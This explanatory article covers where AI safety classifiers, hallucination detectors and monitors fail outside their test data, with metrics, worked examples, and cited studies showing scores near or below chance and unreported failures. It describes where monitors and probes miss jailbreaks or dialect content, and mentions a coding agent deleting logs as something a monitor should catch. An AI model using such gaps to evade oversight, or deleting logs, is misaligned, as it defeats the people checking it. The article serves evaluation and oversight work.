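# Documenting where AI safety classifiers and monitors fail before they are deployed

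## What a failure domain is and how it is measured

AI safety detectors are programs that read an AI system's traffic (the requests people send, the answers it returns, and sometimes its internal workings) and flag items that need attention. Most are machine-learning models. Their developers usually publish one overall score for how well they work, averaged over whatever test items the developer collected. A failure domain is a describable kind of input or use on which a detector fails, such as a topic, a language, a group of speakers, a text length, or a way of integrating the detector into a product. A detector can have several failure domains and still have an excellent average score, because a domain with few test items barely affects the average.

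That definition requires a failure domain to be describable so that people can recognise its members in advance. Prompts in Wolof are a failure domain if the detector fails on them, and a company with customers in Senegal can act on that before buying the detector. The set of items that a detector got wrong does not meet this requirement.

### Four kinds of detector and the people who depend on them

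A guard model labels the prompts or answers of another AI system as safe or unsafe. A school might put one in front of its homework chatbot to block a pupil's question about building a pipe bomb. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) describes guard models that also name the category of harm.

A hallucination detector scores how likely an AI answer is to be false or unsupported. An insurer could use one to hold back an answer about what a policy covers until a clerk has checked it. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) sorts the detection methods into families. Some ask the model the same question several times and measure how much the answers disagree. Others check each claim against a source text, or ask another language model to judge the answer.

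A misuse filter blocks or flags requests for dangerous help. On a public chatbot, it should stop a user who asks how to make a virus spread more easily but let through a student who asks how vaccines work. A monitor is any system that checks an AI model's inputs, outputs, reasoning or internal activity for trouble. For example, it might alert an engineer when a coding agent left running overnight starts deleting logs. Some monitors are probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity instead of its text. The categories overlap, and the same guard model can be a misuse filter in one product and part of a monitor in another.

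Most of the people who rely on the scores did not produce them. In *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) list trust and safety engineers (the staff who choose and tune such tools at a platform), product designers, policymakers and parents. They write that when engineers do not know where a tool fails, teams set thresholds wrongly, send human reviewers to the wrong material, lose confidence in the tool and sometimes abandon it. They base this on experience in the field and give no counts. Their account concerns child-safety classifiers, but nothing about these problems seems specific to child safety.

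### The measures

A detector that gives yes-or-no verdicts has four possible outcomes: harmful items it flags, harmful items it misses, harmless items it flags, and harmless items it doesn't flag. The usual measures are all ratios of the counts of these outcomes.

| Measure | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Recall | The share of harmful items that the detector flags |
| False positive rate | The share of harmless items that the detector flags |
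| Precision | The share of flagged items that are truly harmful |
| Accuracy | The share of all items that the detector gets right |
| F1 score | The harmonic mean of recall and precision: 2 × recall × precision ÷ (recall + precision) |

Most detectors compute a score for each item and flag the item if its score is above a set threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate, so a recall figure means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

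AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a classifier's scores separate harmful items from harmless ones without depending on a single threshold. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from strictest to loosest. The area under it equals the probability that a random harmful item scores higher than a random harmless one. *WaveDetect* (2026), a paper on detecting machine-written text, gives the same interpretation. A value of 1 means every harmful item scores higher than every harmless one, 0.5 is what guessing achieves, and a value below 0.5 means harmless items tend to score higher.

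### Chance level

A detector that ignores its input and flags 30% of items at random flags 30% of the harmful items and 30% of the harmless ones. These two rates are equal whatever proportion such a detector flags, so chance level is the point where recall minus the false positive rate equals zero. Powers (2020), in *Evaluation*, calls this difference "informedness" and treats it as the probability that a verdict is based on information rather than luck. It ranges from 1 (every verdict right) to −1 (every verdict wrong).

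Recall alone cannot show whether a detector does better than chance, because one that flags everything has perfect recall. Accuracy has the opposite weakness, since a detector that never flags anything is 99% accurate when 1% of traffic is harmful. Powers points out that F1 ignores the harmless items that a detector correctly leaves alone. On a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, flagging everything earns a plausible-looking F1 of 0.67. He argues more generally that recall, precision, F1 and accuracy all shift with the proportion of harmful items and with how readily the detector flags, so a worse detector can score higher than a better one.

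### A worked example

Suppose a developer tests a guard model on 10,000 items. The guard is 95% accurate on 9,500 general items. The other 500 are in one dialect, half of them harmful and half harmless. On those, the guard catches 50 of the 250 harmful items (20% recall) and wrongly flags 75 of the 250 harmless ones (a 30% false positive rate).

| Items | Number | Correct verdicts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
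| General | 9,500 | 9,025 | 95% |
| Dialect | 500 | 225 | 45% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,250 | 92.5% |

With an even split between harmful and harmless items, guessing would give 50%, so the guard does worse than guessing in the dialect. This is not visible in the headline figure of 92.5%, because results on the dialect can move that figure only within a five-point range, from 90.25% if the guard got every dialect item wrong to 95.25% if it got every one right.

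Recall minus the false positive rate is 0.20 − 0.30 = −0.10. The standard error of this difference is the square root of (0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 250) + (0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 250), or about 0.038, so the 95% interval (1.96 standard errors either way) runs from about −0.18 to −0.02. The whole interval lies below zero, so chance in sampling is an unlikely explanation. If the same rates came from only 25 items per class, the interval would run from about −0.34 to +0.14, and the guard could be badly reversed in the dialect, no better than chance, or modestly useful. How many items a domain needs depends on how small a gap would matter to the user. The formula assumes that the items are independent. If the 250 harmful prompts are rewordings of 50 originals, the true uncertainty is larger than the formula suggests.

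*Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) tested safety filters for image generators on prompts in standard American English and five other dialects of English, with 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless prompts in each. One open-source filter, NSFW-T, had a recall of 71.6% and a false positive rate of 15.6% in standard American English. In Chicano English, its recall was 76.1% and its false positive rate was 43.8%. Judged by recall alone, the filter was better in Chicano English, but recall minus the false positive rate was only 32 points, compared with 56 in standard American English.

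For African American English, by contrast, recall and the false positive rate each rose by about 16 or 17 points, so the difference between them hardly changed. The filter did no worse by the chance-level test, yet it now blocked about one harmless request in three instead of one in six. Distance from chance measures whether a detector carries information, but a reader needs both rates to see whom its mistakes affect.

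NSFW-T stayed above chance in all of these dialects, and it did better in Jamaican English than in standard English. GPT-5.4 translated the prompts into dialect. Kim and colleagues checked the translations by translating them back, but not with native speakers, so the figures may not apply to what people really type. The general pattern predates image generators. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites a 2019 finding by Sap and colleagues that models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English.

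### Where to cut

The most familiar way to divide a test set is by topic. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) reports that the larger version of Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta, has an average F1 of 0.556 over seven categories of harm. Its F1 is 0.775 in its best category and 0.384 in its worst, so the average does not show how well it performs in either. Test sets can also be divided by language, or by the group of people who write the text or are mentioned in it.

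Developers think less often about input length and deployment route (whether the classifier reads users' prompts or an AI system's answers). *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) gives "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" as an example of a warning about length (a token is a word or piece of a word). *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) tested guard models on descriptions of possible breaches of regulations, presenting each case once as a user's prompt and once as an AI system's answer. The guard model WildGuard had an AUROC of 0.785 on the prompts and 0.875 on the answers, so a buyer who relies on the score for answers but uses the model on prompts gets a weaker detector than expected.

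Combining cuts can reveal more failures, since a guard may handle short texts and Hausa overall but still fail on short texts in Hausa. However, each further cut leaves fewer items in each cell, and every interval is soon about as wide as the one for 25 items per class.

### Four conditions that reports blur

"The detector performs poorly on X" can describe four quite different situations, and each calls for a different response.

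The detector may be no better than chance. Sadhu and colleagues built a test for this from 200 templates, each with two rules and two scenarios. Under one rule, only the first scenario is a violation; under the other, only the second is. The answer therefore can't be determined from the rule or the scenario alone. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, a guard model from Alibaba, scored AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.52. This was inevitable because these guards use fixed categories of harm and never receive the rule. But a guard that does read the rule reached only 0.535. A language model that reasoned step by step reached 0.849 on a subset of the test, so the test is solvable. Changing the threshold does not help a detector that performs at chance, so the user has to keep it out of the domain or find another detector.

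A detector can also fail by flagging almost nothing. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025), the small version of Llama Guard 3 has an F1 of zero on jailbreaks, prompts that try to talk a model out of its rules. It labelled almost all of them safe because its 14 categories do not include such attacks. The paper calls this "a taxonomy mismatch, not a model failure". That diagnosis is fair, but the guard still fails for anyone who installed it to stop jailbreaks, because with recall at zero, recall minus the false positive rate cannot be above zero.

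Often the published score is not enough to make the diagnosis. Azime and colleagues tested guard models on prompts in ten African languages, about half safe and half unsafe, and nearly half of the models had a weighted F1 of 53.1% or less. Weighted F1 averages the F1 for unsafe items and the F1 for safe ones. A coin toss would score about 50%, but so could a guard with a little real information and a lopsided threshold. The models' errors did differ, with the Llama Guard models and WildGuard mostly missing harmful prompts and the others tending to flag harmless ones.

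Reversal is a separate condition, in which the detector's scores carry information but in the wrong direction. Cherif found that three of six hallucination detection methods gave higher hallucination scores to correct answers than to false ones when the answers came from small language models. One of the three, semantic entropy, treats varied answers as a sign of invention. Cherif attributes its reversal to small models' tendency to repeat the same popular misconception when they are wrong and to phrase the answer in several ways when they are right. The other two gave nearly the same score to every answer, which is closer to chance than to reversal, though he classifies all three as "inversion".

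The standard remedy for a detector that scores below chance is to flip its verdicts, since Powers describes such a system as a good one with its labels swapped. Cherif did this for all three methods, but for one of the models it lowered semantic entropy's AUROC on science questions from 0.693 to 0.307. That result rests on 50 questions, and about 93% of answers in the science set were hallucinated, so the exact figures are not very reliable. Still, a flip helps only where the detector is consistently below chance, and a detector may be below chance only in some domains. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) has a clearer case. At one setting, a detector of AI-made images ranked fakes from two image generators as more genuine than real photographs but ranked fakes from five others correctly. A simple sign error in the code can't explain this, because it would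 have flipped the results for all seven generators.

Reporting rules sometimes remove the distinction. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), a study of monitors for AI agents, labels any AUROC below 0.60 "near chance" and notes that this includes intervals wholly below 0.5. This is harmless for deciding whether the detector is usable as shipped, but it hides a systematic effect from the reader.

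Some detectors rank items well but perform poorly at the threshold they come with. In tests by Sadhu and colleagues, Qwen3Guard had an AUROC of 0.908 on the standard compliance cases (not the crossed ones), but its F1 was only 0.158. The guard models in that comparison caught only 8% to 22% of violations at their shipped thresholds, because their makers had set those thresholds for other kinds of harm. When the researchers reset Qwen3Guard's threshold using ten labelled pairs of cases, its F1 rose to 0.804. The small Llama Guard 3 rose only to 0.580, which is lower than a detector would score by flagging everything, since half the cases are violations. Its AUROC of 0.749 shows that it still ranks violations above compliant cases more often than chance.

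So a detector with a high AUROC may still perform badly as installed. *SIFT* (2026) proves a related point, that a detector can rank items almost perfectly even when a large share of them sit so close to the threshold that a slight change to the text flips the verdict. Resetting the threshold may not fix a bad result, either. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) distinguishes "threshold shift", which a reset fixes, from "ranking collapse", which it does not. When the researchers moved probes from one public safety benchmark to another, they found ranking collapse, with AUROC falling to between 0.48 and 0.67. Even with the best threshold chosen in hindsight, the probes caught 7% to 15% of hazards at a 5% false positive rate, compared with 34% to 89% for probes trained on the new benchmark. Distinguishing the two problems requires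 labelled items from the domain, which a buyer may not have.

The last condition is that nobody has tested the detector in the domain. This is easy to miss because it produces no bad score. Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) warn in *EvalCards* that a claim of multilingual support does not establish which languages the developer tested. Even a test that is run may produce no score. In Cherif's study, 18 of the 72 combinations of method, model and subject have no AUROC because their answers were all correct or all false, and AUROC measures how well a method ranks one kind above the other. An empty cell like these is evidence of neither failure nor success, and a report that prints only the cells with numbers may lead readers to assume that the rest are fine.

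### What the original model card asked for

The standard place for such information is the model card, a short document that a developer publishes with a model to state its intended use, performance and limits. Mitchell and colleagues proposed it in 2018. They had in mind cases such as commercial face recognition systems whose poor performance on darker-skinned women was discovered only after the systems were in use. Their card runs to one or two pages and has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations.

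The proposal's main requirement is disaggregated results, meaning separate results for each group or condition instead of one average. It covers three kinds of factor that can change performance: groups of people, the instruments that capture the input (such as a camera or microphone) and the environment of use. Developers should report results for each factor alone and in combination, with confidence intervals because estimates for small subgroups are less reliable. They should also report the decision threshold and why they chose it.

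The card requires developers to state limits in several sections. The intended use section lists out-of-scope uses, an idea borrowed from warning labels on food and toys. In the factors section, developers list which factors could foreseeably matter and which ones they evaluated. Comparing the two lists exposes untested domains, and developers should explain any differences. The caveats then name any relevant groups missing from the test data. The example card for a smile detector lists race and skin type among the factors that could matter, but states that it reports results only by age and gender.

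A second example card covers a classifier of toxic comments, Perspective API's TOXICITY model, and breaks down the results by the identity terms in a comment. The first version did badly on comments with words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and a later version largely closed the gap. This card is less informative about the four conditions than the smile detector's card, which gives false positive and false negative rates at a stated threshold, so a reader can work out the distance from chance in each group. The toxicity card reports a variant of AUROC, which can reveal a poor ranking but not a useless threshold. The proposal leaves the choice of metric to the developer and does not ask for a comparison with chance.

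Model cards have since become routine for general AI models, although François and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that child-safety tools still lacked them. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that the accuracy of their model cards depends on the honesty of whoever writes them. They thought it unlikely that anyone could soon standardise cards tightly enough to prevent misleading ones, deliberate or not. They also wanted outside audits, adversarial testing and channels for user complaints.

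## Hallucination detectors that fall to chance outside their test data

Most hallucination detectors are research methods, and other researchers can rerun them on data the developers never used, often with poor results. A detector with a respectable AUROC on its developers' dataset can drop to about 0.5, which is chance, on another dataset, and some drop well below that. Several of these studies also trace high scores to quirks of the test data.

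### How the detectors work

Some detectors have the model answer the same question several times, with some randomness, and compare the answers. A model that has learned the capital of Australia should produce Canberra every time, while one that is guessing may produce Sydney, Melbourne and Canberra. SelfCheckGPT, a common method of this kind, checks whether the extra answers contradict the original one. Semantic entropy sorts the answers into groups with the same meaning and computes −Σ p log p, where p is the share of answers in each group. For five answers, the result ranges from 0 when they all agree to log 5, or about 1.6, when they all differ. Generating five or ten extra answers per question is slow, and these methods cannot catch a mistake that the model makes every time.

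Some hallucination detectors check an answer against a source text, such as the document the model had to summarise, so they only work when a source is available. They typically use a natural language inference model, a classifier that judges whether one text follows from another, to estimate the probability that the source supports each claim. The hallucination score is one minus the average of these probabilities.

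Detectors can also use the model's internal activity. As a language model processes text, each layer turns every token into a list of thousands of numbers, called a hidden state. A probe uses these numbers to estimate the probability that the answer is false. Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply each number by a weight and add up the results. Developers set the weights using answers that people or another model have labelled. Laboratories use the same technique to look for misuse and lying. Probes take little compute to run, but most need access to the internals of the model that wrote the answer, which closed commercial models don't provide.

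### The RAGTruth scores

*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025), from Samsung's AI research centre in Warsaw, is the most direct test of this last kind of detector. It examines ReDeEP, then the leading method on the RAGTruth dataset. ReDeEP's hallucination score rises when the model attends less to the text it was given, and when the model's stored knowledge changes the output more.

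RAGTruth contains 17,790 answers from six language models, in which human annotators marked every part that the supplied text does not support. The models answered everyday questions from short passages, summarised news articles, or described a business from structured data in JSON format (a task known as data-to-text).

ReDeEP had an AUROC of 0.73 over the whole dataset on answers from the model Llama-2 7B. When Dubanowska and colleagues computed it separately for each task, they got 0.64 for questions, 0.58 for summaries and 0.40 for data-to-text. The test set has only about 150 answers per task from this model, so a detector at chance would usually score between 0.4 and 0.6 (the range is slightly wider for data-to-text, where few answers are free of hallucinations). Only the result on questions is clearly better than guessing.

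The overall score is higher because the tasks differ in difficulty. Llama-2 7B hallucinated in 86% of its data-to-text answers, compared with 52% of its answers to questions and 46% of its summaries. A detector that gives higher scores to data-to-text answers will therefore score well on the pooled data, even if it can't tell which of those answers contain hallucinations. To measure this effect, the researchers tested a rule that flags every data-to-text answer and nothing else. It reached an AUROC of 0.712. The ReDeEP paper had reported 0.733 and 0.746 for two versions of its method, and 0.704 and 0.714 for two earlier probes, SAPLMA and SEP.

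A simple probe on the model's hidden states picked out the JSON prompts perfectly, so the information needed to recognise the task was available. This does not prove that ReDeEP works by recognising the task. Dubanowska and colleagues point out that the dataset is not at fault. The original RAGTruth paper reported its results task by task, and some later papers merged them.

### The same detectors on other datasets

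The researchers also trained detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and vice versa. They used ReDeEP, SAPLMA, and three classifiers of their own: a logistic regression (a linear probe), a random forest, and a classifier on the features of a sparse autoencoder (a network that breaks hidden states into more interpretable parts). These are the AUROC figures for Llama-2 7B, with all tasks pooled. SAPLMA's score on RAGTruth differs from the one above because it comes from the researchers' own run.

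| Detector | RAGTruth only | Trained on RAGTruth, tested on SQuAD | Trained on SQuAD, tested on RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReDeEP | 0.73 | 0.52 | no result |
| SAPLMA | 0.75 | 0.55 | no result |
| Logistic regression | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Random forest | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

Transferring detectors between the three tasks within RAGTruth was no easier. A logistic regression trained on one task scored between 0.45 and 0.56 on the other two. ReDeEP has no trained weights, but its developers tune its settings for each dataset. With Llama-3 8B, it scored 0.62 on a third dataset, Dolly, when the researchers tuned it on that dataset, and 0.50 when they used the settings for RAGTruth.

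A logistic regression trained on SQuAD itself scored 0.69, so the dataset's difficulty doesn't fully explain the drop, although ReDeEP stayed at 0.52. Some of the drop may come from the two datasets defining hallucination differently. In RAGTruth, a hallucination is anything the supplied text doesn't support. For SQuAD, the researchers had Llama-3 70B compare each answer with a reference answer, so a supported answer to a slightly different question could count as a hallucination. A company that buys a detector would face the same problem, though, because its definition of a bad answer is unlikely to match the training labels exactly.

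A study of a larger set of domains found a similar result. In 2025, Gao and colleagues had identified "hallucination neurons", fewer than 0.1% of the neurons in a model's feed-forward layers, whose activity predicts whether an answer will be wrong. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, looked for such neurons in six domains and five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They trained a classifier on each domain and tested it on all six. The average AUROC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains. In the table below, rows are training domains, columns are test domains, and values are averaged over the five models.

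| | General | Legal | Financial | Science | Moral | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.861 | 0.582 | 0.617 | 0.604 | 0.634 | 0.510 |
| Legal | 0.525 | 0.796 | 0.556 | 0.698 | 0.552 | 0.517 |
| Financial | 0.526 | 0.595 | 0.811 | 0.560 | 0.602 | 0.494 |
| Science | 0.559 | 0.722 | 0.542 | 0.802 | 0.572 | 0.523 |
| Moral | 0.601 | 0.578 | 0.618 | 0.547 | 0.846 | 0.530 |
| Code | 0.470 | 0.507 | 0.508 | 0.542 | 0.508 | 0.585 |

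Code is the weakest domain even for a classifier trained on it, which scores 0.585. Classifiers trained on the other domains average 0.515 on code, so a developer who tested only on general knowledge (0.861) would not see the problem.

The best transfer is between law and science, at about 0.7 in both directions and above 0.84 with the model Mistral-7B. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest the reason is that both domains need structured logical reasoning, but it could also be that both tests are multiple-choice. They count any wrong answer as a hallucination, including a misjudged tone in a financial sentence or a missed security flaw in a program. The domains therefore differ in task as well as subject, and the study can't separate the effects of the two.

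Detectors that check a source can fail in the same way. In *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Chundru and Biswas (2026) trained DeBERTa, a language model, to compare answers with their sources. It scored 0.977 on HaluEval, a benchmark for which ChatGPT was instructed to write false answers, but 0.515 on SciFact, a set of biomedical claims with evidence from research abstracts. They note that it labelled nearly every SciFact claim a hallucination. Its accuracy (0.349) and F1 (0.517) match what a detector would get by flagging all 106 test claims if 37 of them were false. A model trained on biomedical papers and then on 484 SciFact examples scored 0.808.

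A detector can also fail when a different model writes the answers. *CHORD* (2026) describes a small pilot with three models of about 8 billion parameters. SAPLMA, SEP and another trained detector did well on the model they were trained on but were nearly random on the other two. This is fairly unsurprising, since separately trained models need not store the same information in the same place. A customer who upgrades the chatbot may therefore have to retrain the detector.

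### How a detector can be reversed

Every detector assumes that its signal either rises or falls as an answer becomes more likely to be false. For example, it may assume that more disagreement between answers, or more activity in certain neurons, means the answer is more likely to be false. Where the opposite is true, AUROC falls below 0.5. A detector with an AUROC of 0.2 is as informative as one with 0.8, but only for a user who knows that its scores are reversed in that domain.

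Detectors that compare sampled answers assume that a model's false answers will vary. This assumption fails when a model is consistently wrong, as with the small models in Cherif's study that kept repeating popular misconceptions. Whether more disagreement between answers indicates a hallucination or a correct answer can also depend on the model. *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026) tested SelfCheckGPT on models that answer questions about medical images, and it scored 0.76 with one model and 0.43 with another.

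A trained classifier can also learn a weight that has the opposite meaning in another domain. With the model Nemotron-4B, the classifier that Vaddi and Vaddi trained on code scored 0.210 on moral questions. With Phi-3.5, the classifier trained on law scored 0.256 on moral questions. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that some neurons that predict errors in one domain predict correct answers in another. These low scores call for some caution because they are among 150 cross-domain results and some of the test sets are tiny. The smallest has 26 answers, so a detector at chance could score anywhere from 0.27 to 0.73 on it. The neurons also seem to reflect errors rather than cause them, because switching them off changed the rate of wrong answers by only about 0.2 percentage points.

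The most extreme reversals come from statistics that describe the shape of a model's hidden states. Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025) tested three of them in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* The hidden score measures the volume the hidden states span per token. Matrix entropy measures how evenly they spread over different directions, and the attention score measures how much each token attends to itself. Higher values are supposed to indicate hallucination.

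The researchers created artificial answers to maths, history and counting questions, and introduced different kinds of flaws. Some answers were wrong, some stopped early, and some were incoherent, repeating the answer several times with a different number each time. The researchers measured how well each statistic separated the flawed answers from the correct ones in Llama 3.1 8B.

| Statistic | Wrong answers, maths only | Wrong answers, all subjects | Incoherent, all subjects | Cut short, all subjects |
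|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden score | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.83 |
| Matrix entropy | 0.92 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.39 |
| Attention score | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.83 |

Each figure is the best result from any of the model's 32 layers, so the hidden score did not exceed 0.03 on incoherent answers at any layer. In maths and history, the hidden and attention scores were both 0.00, so every incoherent answer scored as more truthful than every correct one.

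Length may explain much of this. Incoherent answers in this dataset are long because they repeat themselves, and answers that stop early are short. Repetition adds tokens but few new directions, which shrinks the volume per token, and each token in a longer text has more others to attend to. Both effects lower the score. Matrix entropy has a maximum that grows with the number of tokens, so length should make it err in the opposite direction, and it does. If this is right, the statistics partly measure answer length, and they would rank answers backwards wherever hallucinations are short but the score treats long answers as hallucinated, or vice versa.

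The table also shows pooling having the opposite effect to the one it had in RAGTruth. The hidden score falls from 0.92 in maths to 0.57 over all subjects, because its typical values differ more between subjects than between right and wrong answers. Yeats and colleagues largely fixed this by comparing each answer with copies in which they raised or lowered the number by 1, 2 or 5. With this correction, the hidden score and matrix entropy both reached 0.96 over all subjects, even for the smallest errors. Numbers are easy to alter in this way, but it is much less clear how to alter a summary.

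Chundru and Biswas found a milder case. One input to their combined detector was the similarity between the answer and its source text, which alone had an AUROC of about 0.38 on HaluEval. They call this nearly random and explain that true and false answers share the same vocabulary. Shared vocabulary would explain a score near 0.5, but with 4,500 test items, 0.38 is too far from 0.5 to be chance, so there must be some systematic difference. Chundru and Biswas don't say which way they scored the feature. If they counted similarity as a sign of truth, the false answers resembled their sources more closely than the true ones did, perhaps because ChatGPT wrote them to be plausible. If they counted it as a sign of hallucination, the feature was scored backwards. Either way, it hurt the combined detector, which scored 0.960, compared with 0.978 for the best of its other inputs.

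### Good scores that mislead

The highest score for any subject in Cherif's benchmark, HalluScan, is an AUROC of 0.932 for self-consistency (agreement among five sampled answers) on commonsense questions. Only 5 of the 200 answers to these questions were hallucinations. AUROC is the average share of correct answers that a hallucination outranks, so this score averages only five values. A sixth hallucination that ranked below every correct answer would lower it to 0.78. Cherif recommends caution because there are so few hallucinations, but also gives a 95% interval of 0.883 to 0.976. That interval is too narrow to be reassuring, because it comes from resampling the same five cases.

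A second problem with this score is that it pools answers from four models. Three of them made no mistakes on these questions, so all five hallucinations must have come from the fourth, SmolLM2-1.7B. On that model's answers alone, self-consistency scored 0.778. The pooled score is probably higher because SmolLM2's answers vary more than the other models' answers, whether or not they are right. As in RAGTruth, the score partly measures whether the detector can tell where an answer came from.

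Correct answers can be the scarce class instead. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) tested detectors on small models that answered only 5 to 12 of 200 trivia questions correctly. With one of the models, counting the words and phrases shared by the sampled answers scored 0.836, ahead of SelfCheckGPT at 0.723 and semantic entropy at 0.691. The confidence intervals were up to 0.36 wide, so this doesn't establish that counting words is better, but it shows no advantage on these questions for the methods that take more computation.

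A text baseline can also expose a flaw in the dataset. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detection methods on six datasets. In four of these, including HaluEval, the prompt contains the answers to be judged, and the model does not write its own. A baseline that used only the similarity in wording between the false answer and the reference answer, and nothing from inside the model, had an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval. The paper's own probe, DRIFT, scored 0.96, so its result is no evidence that it detects anything beyond differences in wording.

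The baseline has an advantage over real detectors because it sees the correct answer, but two other results strengthen the case. When Hussain and Kantarcioglu had the model write its own answers to the HaluEval questions, DRIFT fell from 0.96 to 0.62. When Chundru and Biswas removed the source text from HaluEval's question-answering items, the F1 score of their source-checking detector only fell from 0.97 to 0.96, so it can't have been relying on the source for those items. On summaries, F1 fell from 0.96 to 0.73.

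Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe RAGTruth as unsolved and say every method scores between 0.43 and 0.57, but their own results include one method at 0.78 and another at 0.39. They used only 500 RAGTruth answers, and other researchers with far more training data have done much better on it.

### How current methods compare

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) ran 16 detectors on 17 datasets, with answers from four open models. It fitted and tested each detector within the same dataset, so the results show what the methods can do in favourable conditions but don't measure how well they transfer to other datasets.

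Detector performance varies a great deal. On answers from Llama-3.1 8B, SAPLMA had an AUROC of 0.93 for tool calls (choosing a program and filling in its inputs), 0.81 for question answering, 0.71 for code and 0.67 for summaries. MIND, another method that reads internal activity, scored 0.84 on RAGTruth with Qwen3-14B and 0.54 on code. No detector scored above 0.70 on summaries with any of the four models. Asking a model to state its own confidence gave scores between 0.50 and 0.69, depending on the model and the task.

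Access to a model's internals raises the best scores that detectors reach, but it does not guarantee a good score. With Llama-3.2 3B, the average was about 0.66 whether the methods used text alone, word probabilities or hidden states.

None of the more than 500 AUROC figures in the main table is below 0.50, though many are within a point or two of it. Detectors at chance should score below 0.50 about half the time. The most likely explanation is that the benchmark uses whichever direction of each score works better on each dataset. That would hide every case where the direction reverses, and someone who installs the detector has no labels to choose the direction with.

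### Where detectors do transfer

Dubanowska and colleagues wrote that no method they knew of worked outside its training data, but that new ones might. Several papers from 2026 report such methods. *TriLens* (2026) describes a probe that tracks how uncertain the model is at each layer. Its developers trained it on each of four benchmarks and tested it on the other three, where it averaged 0.848 and never fell below 0.79. In the same tests, SAPLMA averaged 0.678, weak but clearly above chance. The detector in *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) was trained on trivia questions and also worked on DROP, a reading test that often requires arithmetic. It averaged about 0.72 over three models and reached 0.852 with Mistral. *Zero-source LLM Hallucination Detection with Human-like Criteria Probing* (2026) also reports good transfer between question-answering datasets.

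RAGTruth now has a much better detector. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) trains a linear probe on the hidden states of a separate "observer" model that reads the source, the question and the finished answer. Because the probe doesn't need access to the model that wrote the answer, it also works for closed models. Trained on 15,090 examples, it scored 0.88 to 0.89 on the whole test set across four different observers. It also passes the test that ReDeEP failed, with 0.86 to 0.88 on data-to-text, 0.86 to 0.87 on questions and 0.77 to 0.84 on summaries. One probe worked for all six models that wrote the answers, and leaving a model out of the training data lowered the score by only about 0.02. Asking the observer whether the answer was supported worked far less well. With Llama 3.1 8B as the observer, its replies scored 0.418, which is below chance, while the probe scored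 0.888.

Some hallucination detectors do generalise, but it is harder to say in advance which ones will. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) tested five published detectors on the six sources that make up a benchmark called HaluBench. Two of them, RAUQ and INTRYGUE, generally transferred, while those that use one source to select particular parts of the model did not. This suggests that detectors with less to fit transfer better. But average scores hide failures on individual sources. INTRYGUE did worse than chance on DROP, scoring 0.38 to 0.41 whichever source it was fitted on, and no detector scored above 0.53 on FinanceBench, a set of questions about company accounts.

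### A narrower target, and an accurate card

Dubanowska and colleagues recommend that researchers stop trying to detect hallucination in general and define a narrower target, such as whether the model learned about the person or thing in the question during training, or whether its answer draws on the supplied text or on what it learned in training. They also recommend that detectors identify the incorrect part of an answer, and that developers compare each detector with a simple rule and a simple probe and test it on a dataset they did not use for training or tuning.

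*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) gives a good reason to specify exactly what a detector predicts. Its probes achieved an AUROC of at least 0.98 at detecting errors that the researchers had inserted, but only 0.47 to 0.53, about chance, at predicting whether such an error would make the final answer wrong. Saying that these probes detect errors would be true, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to know which final answers to trust.

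An accurate card for ReDeEP, as used with Llama-2 7B, could have been short:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| What it detects | Statements that the supplied text does not support |
| Questions | AUROC 0.64 |
| Summaries | 0.58, not clearly better than chance |
| Data-to-text | 0.40, no better than chance and possibly reversed |
| All three together | 0.73; a rule that flags every data-to-text answer gets 0.71 |
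| SQuAD | 0.52, chance level |
| Settings from another dataset | Can reduce it to chance (0.50 on Dolly, with Llama-3 8B) |
| Other kinds of text | Treat as untested |

A card for a probe should also state the conditions the probe runs under. Rathmayr and colleagues found that their probe's AUROC fell by between 0.02 and 0.16 when they accidentally loaded the observer at a different numerical precision than in training. They have not tested the probe on compressed models, which many companies use to save money. They also report that its F1 score at the default threshold drops to about 0.40 for models that hallucinate in only around 10% of answers, although its average F1 is as high as 0.76.

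Some developers already state plainly that their detectors transfer poorly to new data. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) introduces a probe that usually beats a standard one on familiar data, but states that neither "transfers robustly across substantially different datasets".

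## Open guard models: what their model cards say and what outside tests found

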